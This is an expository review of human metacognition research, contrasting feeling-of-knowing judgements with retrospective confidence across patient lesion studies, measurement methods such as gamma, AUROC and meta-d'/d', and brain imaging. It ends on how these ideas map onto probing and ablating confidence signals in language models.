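# Prospective and retrospective metacognition in humans, and what their dissociations predict for language models

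## Judging one's own knowledge before and after an answer

Metacognition means judging or regulating one's own thinking. Psychologists have closely measured one part of it, the ability to tell whether one knows something. They can ask a person for this judgement before or after the person answers a question. Some people with brain injuries become worse at one of these judgements but not the other, which suggests that the two depend on partly different processes. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also produce both judgements, and researchers have begun to compare them.

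Suppose an experimenter asks someone to name the largest planet in the solar system, and the person cannot recall it. The experimenter asks whether the person would recognise the answer on seeing it, and the person says probably. The experimenter then shows four options, Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. The person picks Jupiter and estimates an 80 per cent chance of being right.

The "probably" expresses a feeling of knowing, a judgement that one will recognise an answer one cannot now recall. It is prospective because it predicts future success. The 80 per cent is retrospective confidence, a judgement, made after answering, of how likely the answer is to be correct. The person had only the question and whatever it brought to mind when making the first judgement, but by the second they also had a chosen answer, three rejected ones, and a sense of how easy or hard the choice had been.

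### Hart's procedure

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the recall-judgement-recognition experiment, which dozens of later studies copied. Participants first try to answer general-information questions from memory. For each question they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the answer. A multiple-choice test on those questions then shows which predictions were correct.

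The design works because recognition is usually easier than recall. People often recognise a name they could not produce, so someone who fails to recall an answer may still have it in memory. If the feeling of knowing were unrelated to memory, people would recognise the answers they felt they knew no more often than the rest. Hart ran the experiment twice, with 22 and 16 people, and found that the feeling predicted relatively accurately what they would recognise.

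In Hart's test, people predict whether they will recognise an answer they couldn't recall. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, describe such predictions as usually reliably above chance but far from perfect. In their first experiment, 32 students answered questions until each had missed 21. The students then compared the missed questions three at a time, choosing the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognise. The resulting ranking predicted recognition with a correlation of 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

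Some questions mislead nearly everyone. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reports that when Israeli participants were asked which US state is home to Yale University, none gave the right answer (Connecticut) and 42% gave a wrong one. Participants who couldn't name a state still had an unduly strong feeling that they knew the answer.

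Hart's definition also combined a sense that one knows the answer with an expectation of identifying it on a later test, though a person can have one without the other. *Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments from the Subject's Perspective* compared people who attended to one or the other, and those who treated the judgement as a prediction were considerably more accurate. So what an experimenter measures depends partly on how the participant understood the request, which also matters when the participant is a language model and the request is a prompt.

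Psychologists call a prediction that someone makes while studying a judgement of learning. For example, a person sees the word pair "digit–hungry" and estimates the chance of recalling "hungry" later when shown only "digit". Fleming and Dolan (2012), in *The neural basis of metacognitive ability*, class both the judgement of learning and the feeling of knowing as prospective. A judgement of learning comes before any test, whereas a feeling of knowing follows a failed search of memory.

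Research on language models has borrowed these names loosely. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) likens a model's confidence after answering to a judgement of learning. In psychology, people make that judgement before the test, whereas Kale measures retrospective confidence. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask a model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They call the result a functional feeling of knowing and say they do not imply subjective experience.

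Pre-answer confidence is a safer term for a model's estimate, before it answers, of how likely its answer is to be correct. Unlike Hart's participants, who judged only the questions they had just failed, a model usually judges every question, including easy ones, and a wide range of difficulty makes any judge look better. Hart's participants also predicted whether they would recognize the answer in a list, whereas a model usually predicts whether it will produce the correct answer itself. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) similarly separates anticipatory from retrospective confidence in models, and notes that most earlier work measured confidence only after the answer.

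### Measuring how good a judgement is

A person can misjudge their own knowledge in two unrelated ways. They can be biased, meaning that their confidence is too high or too low on average. They can also have low metacognitive sensitivity, meaning that their confidence differs little between correct and incorrect answers. Someone who reports 90% confidence in every answer and gets 90% right has no bias but also no sensitivity, because their confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

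Here are eight answers from an invented person, with the confidence that went with each.

| Outcome | Confidence (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Four correct answers | 90, 80, 60, 40 |
| Four incorrect answers | 70, 60, 30, 20 |

Average confidence is about 56% and accuracy is 50%, so this person is slightly overconfident. Adding ten points to every rating would increase the overconfidence without changing sensitivity.

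To compute the gamma correlation, pair each correct answer with each incorrect one, which gives 16 pairs. In 12 of them the correct answer has the higher confidence; statisticians call these pairs concordant. In three the incorrect answer has the higher confidence (discordant), and in one the two are tied at 60. Gamma is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the sum of the two:

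gamma = (12 − 3) / (12 + 3) = 0.60

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means confidence carries no information about correctness. It uses only the order of the ratings, so it does not matter whether a step from 20 to 30 means as much to the person as a step from 80 to 90. Most older studies of feeling of knowing report gamma, and the 0.29 above is one such value.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same 16 pairs supply it, with a tie counting as half:

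AUROC = (12 + 0.5) / 16 = 0.78

The name AUROC comes from another way to compute the same number. Answers first count as "confident" only if they are rated 90 or more, then 80 or more, and so on down the scale. A curve shows the share of correct answers that count as confident at each threshold against the share of incorrect answers that do, and the AUROC is the area under it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) defines the measure in the same way for scores that a researcher computes from a model's internal states.

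Higham and Higham (2018), in *New improved gamma*, show that without ties gamma equals twice the AUROC minus 1. That formula would give 0.56 for the table, but gamma is 0.60 because it ignores the single tied pair. The discrepancy can be much larger with coarser ratings. Suppose the invented person may say only "sure" or "unsure". If they say "sure" from 75% upwards, no discordant pairs remain, so gamma is 1.00 while AUROC is 0.75. If they say "sure" from 50% upwards, gamma is 0.50 and AUROC is 0.63. The person's knowledge and underlying confidence in each answer are the same in both cases.

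This is the main reason Fleming and Lau (2014) advise against gamma in *How to measure metacognition*. AUROC requires no assumptions about how confidence is distributed. In theory it also corrects for the overall tendency to give high ratings, but the example suggests that this correction is incomplete in practice.

Neither measure corrects for task difficulty. Someone guessing blindly between two options will be right about half the time but has no information that distinguishes the right guesses from the wrong ones, so their sensitivity must be zero however good they are at self-monitoring. As the task gets easier, the evidence behind right answers differs more from the evidence behind wrong ones, and the same person scores higher even though their self-monitoring ability hasn't changed.

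The ratio meta-d'/d' is an attempt to remove this dependence. It comes from signal detection theory, which treats a decision as a reading of noisy evidence. Suppose a person must say whether a word appeared on an earlier list. Old words produce more evidence of familiarity than new ones on average, with wide scatter, and d' is the distance between the two averages in units of that scatter. A d' of 0 means that the person cannot tell old from new. For any d', the theory specifies how well an ideal rater, who uses all of the evidence behind the decision, could separate right decisions from wrong ones by confidence. Meta-d' is the d' at which an ideal rater's confidence would separate them as well as the real person's did. If a person has a d' of 1.5 but their ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal rater with a d' of 1.05, the ratio is 0.7. Fleming and Lau interpret such a value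 as a loss of 30% of the available evidence between the decision and the rating.

Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested these four measures and 13 others on existing data from two-choice tasks. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, gamma rose by 2.95 standard deviations, AUROC by 2.29 and meta-d' by 2.47, all very large effects. The ratio fell by 0.18, a slight overcorrection. When Rahnev recoded the ratings to imitate people who lean towards high confidence, gamma fell, AUROC and meta-d' rose, and the ratio rose somewhat less. But the ratio varies a good deal from day to day in the same person. Even with 400 trials, its reliability across days was only 0.42, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

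The choice of measure matters when testing whether people who monitor their memory well also monitor other abilities well, such as vision. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* points out that gamma and AUROC can make self-monitoring seem to carry over between two tasks when the same people simply perform well on both. The ratio guards against this, but it needs a two-choice task, which rules out questions with free answers. The theory behind it also assumes that the person has already weighed the evidence and chosen, which describes retrospective confidence much better than a feeling of knowing. Comparisons between the two judgements therefore often use gamma or AUROC, which can make a difference in difficulty look like a difference in insight.

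Multiple-choice tests add a distortion that mainly affects measures of the feeling of knowing, because Hart's procedure ends with such a test. Suppose a person has failed to recall 16 answers, would recognise exactly eight of them, and has a strong feeling of knowing for those eight and a weak one for the others. These judgements are as accurate as possible, but with four options the person will guess about two of the other eight correctly. Those two count as successes the person failed to predict, which lowers AUROC to 0.90. The less a person knows, the larger the share of their correct answers that are lucky guesses. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, showed in simulations that guessing lowers measured sensitivity more for weak performers. In an experiment, they found that sensitivity rose with performance on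 multiple-choice tests but not on tests with free answers. A patient with a damaged memory may therefore seem to have lost some self-knowledge when only their memory is worse.

### Single and double dissociations

In a single dissociation, damage or some other intervention impairs one ability and spares another. In a double dissociation, one kind of damage impairs the first ability and spares the second, and another kind does the reverse.

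Neuropsychologists value double dissociations because a single dissociation may only reflect a difference in difficulty, which is hard to rule out. Suppose that one mechanism produces both feeling of knowing and retrospective confidence, and that feeling of knowing is the harder judgement, with a normal AUROC of 0.65 against 0.85 for confidence. Mild damage to that mechanism could reduce feeling of knowing to chance while confidence remained fairly accurate, and a researcher might conclude that the injury had damaged a separate mechanism. A second group of patients with inaccurate confidence and a normal feeling of knowing would make the single-mechanism explanation very hard to defend, since the same judgement cannot be the more fragile one in both groups. However, two abilities can share most of their machinery and still doubly dissociate if each depends on one part that the other does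 not need. A pattern assembled from different studies, with different tests and a handful of patients in each, is also weaker evidence than one found in a single experiment.

### What goes on inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them in order and computes a probability for every possible next token. To write an answer, the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model has a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector that usually contains thousands of numbers. The layer computes this from the token's hidden state in the layer below and, through a mechanism called attention, from the hidden states of other tokens. In the models relevant here, a hidden state can't depend on later tokens.

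A language model's hidden states over a question are the same whether or not an answer follows, so anything a researcher reads from them is information the model had before it started writing its answer. That information may include the answer itself. By the last token of "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?", the hidden states may already favour "Jupiter", so a judgement made at that point may draw on an answer the model has not yet written. Hart's participants, by contrast, made their judgements after they had searched for the answer and failed to produce it.

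Researchers read hidden states with linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions trained to predict some property from the numbers in a hidden state. Kale asks a model for its confidence once before it solves a problem and once after, and records the hidden state at the last token of each request. For each layer examined, a probe multiplies every number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. Kale fits the weights on some questions and tests them on others. If the probe does well on the test questions, the hidden state contains information about correctness. Testing whether the model uses that information requires changing the hidden states and observing the effect.

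Researchers can intervene on a model's hidden states through steering, patching or ablation. Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states, such as one that points from typical low-confidence states towards high-confidence ones, to see how behaviour changes. Patching replaces hidden states with those from another run of the model. Fu and colleagues corrupt the token that names the subject of a factual question, then restore the original hidden states one layer at a time. If restoring a layer brings back the model's original yes-or-no judgement about whether it can answer, that layer carries something the judgement depends on. Ablation replaces hidden states with an average over many inputs, which removes whatever was specific to the question.

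Ablation is the closest equivalent of a brain lesion in a language model. Unlike a neurologist, the researcher can choose the site, undo the damage, and put the same questions to the same model with and without it. But an altered hidden state may be unlike anything the model computes in normal use, and the model's judgements can then fail for reasons unrelated to self-monitoring.

### The human claims and the question for models

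Three claims about people make the comparison with models worth attempting. The first is that prospective and retrospective judgements depend on partly distinct regions of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Fleming and Dolan tentatively link prospective judgements to its medial part, near the midline, and retrospective judgements to its lateral part, towards the side of the head. The second claim is that brain damage can impair one judgement and spare the other. They cite patients with medial damage who had an inaccurate feeling of knowing but intact confidence, and patients with lateral damage who tended towards the reverse. The third claim, the least settled, is that the judgements differ in domain generality, the extent to which good self-monitoring on one kind of task goes with good self-monitoring on others. Fleming and Dolan still listed it as an open question whether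 metacognitive accuracy carries over between domains such as memory and decision-making at all.

Researchers can test a counterpart of each claim in a language model. Pre-answer and post-answer confidence might depend on different layers, or on different directions within the same hidden states. Pre-answer confidence might predict a model's accuracy well in history but poorly in arithmetic, while post-answer confidence predicts it well in both. One intervention might impair only the pre-answer judgement, and another only the post-answer judgement. Whether models show anything like this, and whether it would mean that they monitor their own knowledge, depends partly on why the two judgements dissociate in humans. In particular, it depends on whether confidence is based on the same signal that produced the answer or comes from a partly separate process that evaluates it.

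## Patients who lose one judgement and keep the other

Korsakoff's syndrome is a brain disorder that can result from alcohol misuse combined with poor nutrition. Its main symptom is a severe inability to form new memories. Shimamura and Squire compared Korsakoff patients with people who had other kinds of amnesia, which cause the same difficulty. They asked both groups for feelings of knowing, which are predictions about which answers they would recognise. According to Fleming and Dolan, the two groups did equally well on the recognition test, but the Korsakoff patients predicted less accurately.

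If poor memory alone made the feeling of knowing inaccurate, it would have been inaccurate in both groups. Something else must differ between them. Frontal lobe damage is a plausible explanation, because Korsakoff's syndrome severely shrinks the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. It also shrinks the thalamus. Later researchers found inaccurate self-monitoring of memory in people who had frontal damage but not amnesia. *Metamemory experiments in neurological populations* (Pannu and Kaszniak, 2005) reviewed such studies.

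This work separates self-monitoring from memory. Researchers can separate judgements made before an answer from those made after it only by studying patients who make both.

### The central contrast

In *A role for right medial prefrontal cortex in accurate feeling-of-knowing judgments*, Schnyer, Verfaellie and colleagues (2004) tested 14 patients with frontal damage. The patients' feeling of knowing was less accurate than that of healthy participants, but their retrospective confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well. The researchers examined where the patients' lesions overlapped and found that inaccurate feeling of knowing was associated with damage to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the frontal lobe next to the midline. The patients also remembered less than the healthy participants, but according to Fleming and Dolan, this could not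 by itself explain the inaccurate predictions.

Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) dealt with the memory problem more directly. Their patients had overlapping damage in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which also lies on the midline but higher up, and they did as well as controls on recognition. Their feeling of knowing was still inaccurate, but their confidence was normal. So two studies found the same dissociation after medial damage, although the two sites are far enough apart that an injury can easily reach one without the other.

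Pannu, Kaszniak and Rapcsak (2005) found the reverse pattern using famous faces. Faces suit this kind of experiment because most people have recognised an actor but failed to recall the name. The patients with frontal damage had inaccurate confidence but a normal feeling of knowing. Fleming and Dolan report that the inaccurate confidence occurred mainly in patients with lateral frontal damage.

These three studies are the main support for the proposed split between medial and lateral prefrontal cortex, and together they appear to show a double dissociation. But the two judgements always covered different sets of answers, and that difference alone can produce dissociations.

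### Which answers each judgement is scored on

Hart's participants judged only the questions they had failed, whereas people rate their confidence in answers they have given. Which questions count towards each score therefore depends on the person's memory, so a brain injury that changes memory also changes both sets of questions.

In an invented example, three people study 40 facts and then take a recall test, followed by a recognition test with four options per question. All three monitor themselves perfectly, giving a high rating to everything that is in their memory and a low rating to everything that isn't. When they don't know an answer they guess, and one guess in four is right. The experimenter scores feeling of knowing on the unrecalled facts and confidence on all 40 recognition answers.

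| | Healthy person | Patient with weak memory | Patient with poor recall only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts recalled | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| Facts recognisable but not recalled | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| Facts not in memory | 8 | 28 | 8 |
| AUROC, feeling of knowing | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| AUROC, confidence | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The patient with a weak memory scores 0.25 lower than the healthy person on feeling of knowing and 0.15 lower on confidence. Lucky guesses cause both drops, and Vuorre and Metcalfe identified them as a problem for multiple-choice tests in general. They lower the feeling-of-knowing score more because the facts the patient recalled, which guessing affects least, count only towards confidence. In a small study, only the larger drop might be statistically significant. The researcher would then report an impaired feeling of knowing and spared confidence in someone with no fault in self-monitoring.

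The last patient stores as much as the healthy person and matches them on recognition, but has trouble retrieving what is stored. This patient's feeling of knowing is slightly better than normal, because the unrecalled set now includes many facts that a healthy person would have recalled, and these are easy to judge. Shimamura and Squire's Korsakoff patients and Modirrousta and Fellows's patients also matched their comparison groups on recognition, so lucky guessing is a poor explanation for what those two studies found. It is harder to exclude for Schnyer and colleagues' patients, whose memory was worse than that of the healthy participants.

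A further problem arises when the experimenter scores confidence on answers that people volunteer, such as the names of faces. Some people say a name as soon as one comes to mind, and others keep quiet unless they are sure. Imagine two patients who each see 40 famous faces:

- They name 12 correctly, with high confidence.
- They make wrong guesses at four, with low confidence.
- Eight names escape them, but they rightly feel they would recognise them.
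- Another eight names escape them, and they rightly feel they would not.
- For the last eight faces, a wrong name comes to mind and feels right.

The cautious patient gives no name for the last eight, reports a strong feeling of knowing, and then picks the wrong name on the recognition test. The impulsive patient gives the wrong name with high confidence. Excluding lucky guesses, the cautious patient's AUROC is 0.75 for feeling of knowing and 1.00 for confidence, while the impulsive patient's is 1.00 for feeling of knowing and 0.67 for confidence.

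These two people show a complete double dissociation even though they have the same fault (a misleading name feels right to them) and differ only in how readily they speak. This possibility is a particular problem for research on the frontal lobes, because frontal damage often makes people less inhibited. Whether it affected the results for famous faces depends on how many wrong names each group volunteered, and on whether the experimenters counted a wrong name as a failure to recall.

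Animal researchers face a more extreme version of the problem. In an opt-out task, an animal can decline a trial it is unsure about and take a smaller, certain reward. Fleming and Dolan point out that such a task cannot measure metacognitive accuracy, because an animal that opts out gives no answer to score.

A simple remedy for all of this is to collect both judgements on every question. This requires a task in which people always give an answer, and researchers have mostly found such tasks in perception.

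### Confidence that fails for dots and survives for words

In *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions*, Fleming, Ryu and colleagues (2014) measured only retrospective confidence, but on two very different tasks. Their seven main patients had lost tissue at the front of the prefrontal cortex during surgery for tumours or epilepsy. The study also included 11 patients with lesions in the temporal lobe, which contains structures essential for memory, and 19 healthy people.

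In the perceptual task, two circles of dots appeared for 0.7 seconds and the participant chose the one with more dots. One circle always held 50 dots. The program reduced the difference between the circles by one dot after two correct answers in a row and increased it by one after each error, so everyone ended up at about 65% correct. In the memory task, participants studied 50 words for 30 to 90 seconds, then saw pairs of words and chose the one from the list in each pair. Both tasks had 200 trials, and participants rated their confidence from 1 to 6 after each choice.

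All three groups were about equally accurate and, on average, equally confident. Fleming and colleagues then computed meta-d'/d', which compares the information in a person's confidence with the information behind their decisions.

| Group | Meta-d'/d', dots | Meta-d'/d', words |
|---|---|---|
| Anterior prefrontal lesions (7) | 0.46 | 1.04 |
| Temporal lobe lesions (11) | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Healthy (19) | 0.88 | 1.09 |

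The prefrontal patients' confidence about dots reflected only about half the information that should have been available to it, while their confidence about words was as good as theory allows. The 95% confidence interval for words ran from 0.78 to 1.29, which excludes a loss nearly as large as the one for dots. A direct test showed that the gap between patients and healthy people differed between the tasks (p = 0.010), and adjusting for IQ, sex and lesion size barely changed that result. The comparison with the temporal lobe patients was less clear, with p = 0.059 on one test and 0.044 on another.

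The study had only seven patients, and their lesions varied a lot. Some extended into other prefrontal areas or the connecting white matter, and the group was too mixed to compare medial with lateral damage. Fleming and colleagues also acknowledge that this is a single dissociation, which could arise if rating confidence is harder for dots than in the other task. They consider this unlikely because both tasks required the same kind of choice and the same rating. But the healthy group's ratio was also lower for dots, so the possibility remains open.

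The temporal lobe patients did worse than healthy people on a standard test of delayed recall, but they judged their own answers about as accurately as healthy people did on both tasks. Fleming and colleagues note that earlier studies of temporal lobe epilepsy found much the same for judgements of learning. Together with the Korsakoff results, this suggests that people with damaged memory can still know fairly well what they remember.

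Schnyer and colleagues found confidence intact in their frontal patients, but Pannu and colleagues found it impaired for famous faces. Confidence may therefore be spared for one kind of material and not another, although the difference might instead come from where the damage was. Fleming and colleagues say they cannot rule out a different result for memory tasks with non-verbal material such as faces.

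Damage to the parietal cortex, which lies outside the frontal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, has also been reported to alter people's confidence about their memories while leaving their performance intact. An account that includes only the medial and lateral prefrontal cortex is probably too simple, even for retrospective judgements.

A patient may also fail to report something that the brain is still monitoring. Fleming and Dolan describe a patient with a large lesion of the left prefrontal cortex who took the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The patient adjusted to the harder trials as healthy people do, and the patient's brain responded normally to the conflict, but the patient could not report that these trials took more effort. Part of the brain was evidently tracking the difficulty, but the information did not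 reach the patient's reports. An inaccurate confidence rating could arise in the same way, with the monitoring intact and only the route to the report damaged.

### Both judgements on every trial

In *Prospective and Retrospective Metacognitive Abilities and Their Association with Impaired Self-awareness*, Yoshida, Sawamura and colleagues (2023) removed the item-selection problem by asking for a prediction and a confidence rating on each of 192 trials. They compared 25 patients who had suffered a traumatic brain injury, typically many years earlier, with 95 healthy people. Each trial began by telling the participant how many dots two circles would contain, such as 7 and 10. The participant predicted their success on a scale from 1 (certainly wrong) to 4 (certainly correct), saw the circles for 0.3 seconds, chose the one with more dots, and rated their confidence on the same scale.

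The patients chose correctly 79% of the time and the healthy people 89%. The patients' meta-d'/d' was about 0.13 lower than the healthy group's for predictions (p = 0.018), but only about 0.04 lower for confidence, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48). Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the patients were particularly impaired at predicting their own performance.

Their figures don't quite support that. Finding a significant group difference in one measure but not in another doesn't show that the two differences differ from each other. The interaction between group and type of judgement tests for that, and it was not significant (p = 0.198). The ratio was higher for confidence than for prediction in both groups, by about 0.33 in healthy people and 0.43 in patients, and the gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. The patients' self-monitoring seems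 to have been somewhat impaired overall, possibly more for predictions.

Healthy people were also much less accurate in their predictions than in their confidence ratings, so a difference in difficulty could explain why prediction suffered more in the patients. Participants also knew the number of dots before they made a prediction, so they could do reasonably well just by noticing that 7 against 10 is easier than 9 against 10. Yoshida and colleagues tested how well the prediction, the confidence rating and the objective difficulty explained each trial's outcome. Predictions carried about as much weight as difficulty in healthy people, but less in the patients. So the patients may have had trouble working out how hard a trial would be, which is a different problem from not knowing their own ability. Of the neuropsychological tests, attention had the highest correlation with the accuracy of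 predictions, at 0.37, although this was not significant in a group of 25. The task also involved nothing like the failed search of memory that comes before a feeling of knowing.

Two other findings do distinguish confidence from predictions. Patients whose confidence was less informative tended to overrate their everyday abilities, compared with ratings from relatives or clinicians. The correlations were −0.46 and −0.45 on two questionnaires, against 0.07 and 0.08 for predictions. In brain scans of 22 of the patients, less informative confidence was associated with damage to three regions of the left prefrontal cortex, but no region was associated with predictions.

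The scans are weak evidence, but they do not favour a tidy division between medial and lateral prefrontal cortex. Two of the three regions are lateral, which fits the idea that confidence depends on lateral prefrontal cortex, but the third, which had the strongest association, is centred only 6 millimetres from the midline. It is low in the frontal lobe, roughly the mirror image of the area where Schnyer and colleagues found that damage impaired the feeling of knowing but not confidence. A second analysis, which went through the brain point by point instead of region by region, found nothing significant, and Yoshida and colleagues call this part of the work exploratory.

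Other studies of traumatic brain injury have mixed results. *Assessing prospective and retrospective metacognitive accuracy following traumatic brain injury remotely* is the largest, with 111 patients and 84 healthy people who took cognitive tests on their smartphones. Both judgements looked impaired in the patients. Their predictions about their memory and attention did not correlate with how well they then did, whereas healthy people's predictions did. The patients were also overconfident afterwards, as they were just as sure of themselves as the healthy group despite doing worse on several tests.

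However, the two scores measure different things. The researchers scored predictions by whether people who expected to do well did better than those who expected to do badly. They scored confidence by subtracting performance from it, which measures bias, so this study cannot show whether the patients had lost metacognitive sensitivity. The patients were also about 14 years older on average than the healthy people.

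*Impaired Metacognition and Reduced Neural Signals of Decision Confidence in Adults* examined confidence on a perceptual and a memory task in 27 patients with traumatic brain injury and 28 healthy people, and reports impaired metacognition in the patients. It also lists three earlier studies that found impaired retrospective confidence in memory tasks. *Metacognitive monitoring in moderate and severe traumatic brain injury* found deficits on some indices of accuracy but not others. Confidence is therefore not always spared after such injuries. This is to be expected because a blow to the head often causes scattered damage, including to the fibres that connect distant regions, and two patients with the same diagnosis may have little damage in common. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that their group may have included patients both with and without impaired confidence, so that the average looked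 normal.

### Lesions in monkeys

Surgical lesions in monkeys are far more precise than the damage an injury or a tumour causes in a person. Kwok, Cai and Buckley (2019), in *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, compared three macaques with lesions in the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex, three with orbitofrontal lesions and seven without lesions.

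The monkeys had to remember the position of a red cross on a touchscreen. Each monkey touched the cross and then a blue square. After a delay, two red crosses appeared, one of them in the original place, and the monkey earned a food pellet by touching that one. One version of the task varied the delay from 1 to 16 seconds, and another varied the distance between the two crosses.

The researchers inferred the monkeys' confidence from their speed, since the monkeys did not report it. They counted responses faster than the animal's median as high confidence and slower ones as low confidence, then calculated how well this division matched right and wrong choices. Neither lesion made the animals less accurate at the task. In the version that varied the distance, the dorsolateral lesions weakened the link between speed and correctness, but the orbitofrontal lesions did not. Three measures, including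 two variants of meta-d'/d', gave the same result.

The experiment clearly shows that a lesion can leave memory intact and disturb something that normally tracks its success. It is less certain that this something is a judgement. People and animals tend to respond faster when they are sure, but a monkey may also respond slowly because it is hesitant or distracted, and a lesion could change its confidence, hesitancy or distractibility. The researchers tried to limit distraction by discarding trials on which the monkey took more than a second to touch the blue square.

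Kwok and colleagues describe a double dissociation between the two regions, but it does not separate two kinds of self-monitoring. The orbitofrontal lesions impaired the ability to update the value of a rule, in a task modelled on a card-sorting test for people. The experiment did not include a prospective judgement.

They also describe experiments in which other researchers used drugs to temporarily inactivate parts of the macaque prefrontal cortex. The monkey placed a bet after each memory decision, which is much closer to a confidence rating than reaction time is. Inactivating one area affected bets about things the monkey had seen long before, and inactivating a second affected bets about more recent ones. A third area, at the very front of the brain, mattered for recognising that something was new. These experiments support a causal role for the prefrontal cortex in retrospective confidence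 and suggest that this judgement has several parts. Because every bet came after the answer, they provide almost no evidence about how retrospective and prospective judgement differ.

### Whether the studies form a double dissociation

Five studies of people bear most directly on the contrast. Four measured both judgements, and the fifth measured confidence on two kinds of material.

| Study | Main damage | Task | Prospective judgement | Confidence |
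|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schnyer and colleagues | Right ventromedial prefrontal | Memory | Impaired | Spared |
| Modirrousta and Fellows | Dorsal anterior cingulate | Memory | Impaired | Spared |
| Pannu, Kaszniak and Rapcsak | Frontal, mainly lateral | Famous faces | Spared | Impaired |
| Yoshida and colleagues | Scattered | Dots | Impaired | No clear difference |
| Fleming and colleagues | Anterior prefrontal | Dots and words | Not tested | Impaired for dots, spared for words |

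The findings in the first two rows are better established than the rest. Two research groups found the same pattern in different patients, and one group's patients matched healthy people on recognition. Even so, the feeling of knowing may simply be the more fragile judgement.

Only the single study in the third row would answer that objection. It differs from the first two rows in its patients and material as well as in the site of damage, and the patients' readiness to volunteer a name could have shifted errors from one score to the other. Nobody has yet repeated the finding in an experiment that scores both judgements on the same items.

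Groups of this size also provide only weak evidence that a judgement is spared. A comparison of 14 patients with 14 healthy people has an 80% chance of detecting an impairment only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations. With seven patients and 19 healthy people, the impairment must be at least about 1.3 standard deviations. Even Yoshida and colleagues' much larger groups could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more. All of these studies would usually have missed a moderate loss of accuracy in the supposedly intact judgement, so the interaction test is very important. Fleming and colleagues found a significant interaction, which makes their dissociation between dots and words more secure than Yoshida and colleagues' dissociation between prediction and confidence, even though they tested fewer patients.

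The patient studies suggest a double dissociation but do not establish one. There is fairly good evidence that frontal damage can make a person's feeling of knowing inaccurate while their memory is no worse than a comparison group's, and that their confidence may remain useful when this happens. The opposite case, in which confidence becomes inaccurate but the feeling of knowing does not, is plausible but has much weaker support. A convincing test would use the same experiment for patients with medial damage and patients with lateral damage, ask every participant for both judgements about every item, and require an answer each time so that differences in caution could not affect which items were analysed. The two groups would have to show opposite patterns, with a significant interaction between the site of the damage and the type of judgement.

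## Brain imaging and recordings of the two judgements

Fleming and Dolan propose that accurate prospective judgements depend on the medial prefrontal cortex and accurate retrospective ones on lateral and anterior areas. They base this on studies of patients and on brain scans of healthy people. In one study they cite, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active during accurate feeling-of-knowing judgements. In another, people whose judgements of learning were more accurate had more activity there when they predicted correctly. For retrospective confidence, they cite a visual working-memory experiment in which people whose confidence was more informative had more activity near the front of the right lateral prefrontal cortex.

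The ventromedial prefrontal cortex may support prospective judgements because it has strong connections with memory structures in the temporal lobe and helps people imagine the future, which could be useful for predicting what they will recognise. Lateral and anterior prefrontal areas may support retrospective judgements by keeping information about a recent decision available until the person rates their confidence in it.

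However, the evidence for medial areas came from memory tasks, and most of the evidence for lateral and anterior areas came from visual tasks. A region that helps people judge their memory, whether before or after answering, would therefore seem to support prospective judgements, and one that helps them judge what they saw would seem to support retrospective judgements. To separate the effect of timing from that of material, experimenters have to collect both judgements about the same kind of material.

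### Both judgements in one scanning session

Chua, Schacter and Sperling (2009), in *Neural Correlates of Metamemory*, studied both judgements with functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. Participants saw 270 faces three times each and then once more with an invented first name. About 20 minutes later, in the scanner, they saw each face again and indicated whether they knew the name, had high confidence that they would recognise it, or had low confidence. They then chose among three names. After about two-thirds of these choices, they rated their confidence on a similar scale.

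On some trials, participants instead rated how pleasant the face looked, either before or after choosing the name. This rating requires a subjective decision but no memory of the name, so it helped the researchers distinguish judging one's memory from judging in general. The researchers could analyse only 13 of the 20 people they scanned, because the others gave too few responses of some kinds.

Participants recognised 54% of the names when their feeling of knowing was high and 43% when it was low. They recognised 52% when their confidence was high and 40% when it was low. The two judgements were about equally informative, so differences in brain activity are unlikely to arise just because one was much more informative than the other.

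Much of the activity was common to both judgements. Compared with choosing a name or rating pleasantness, both came with more activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, on the midline towards the back of the brain, and around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, and with less activity in visual areas. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a shift of attention from the picture to the contents of memory. A ventral medial prefrontal area was more active during both judgements than when people chose a name, but no more active than when they rated pleasantness, which gives no reason to link it to prospective judgements in particular, or even to judgements about memory.

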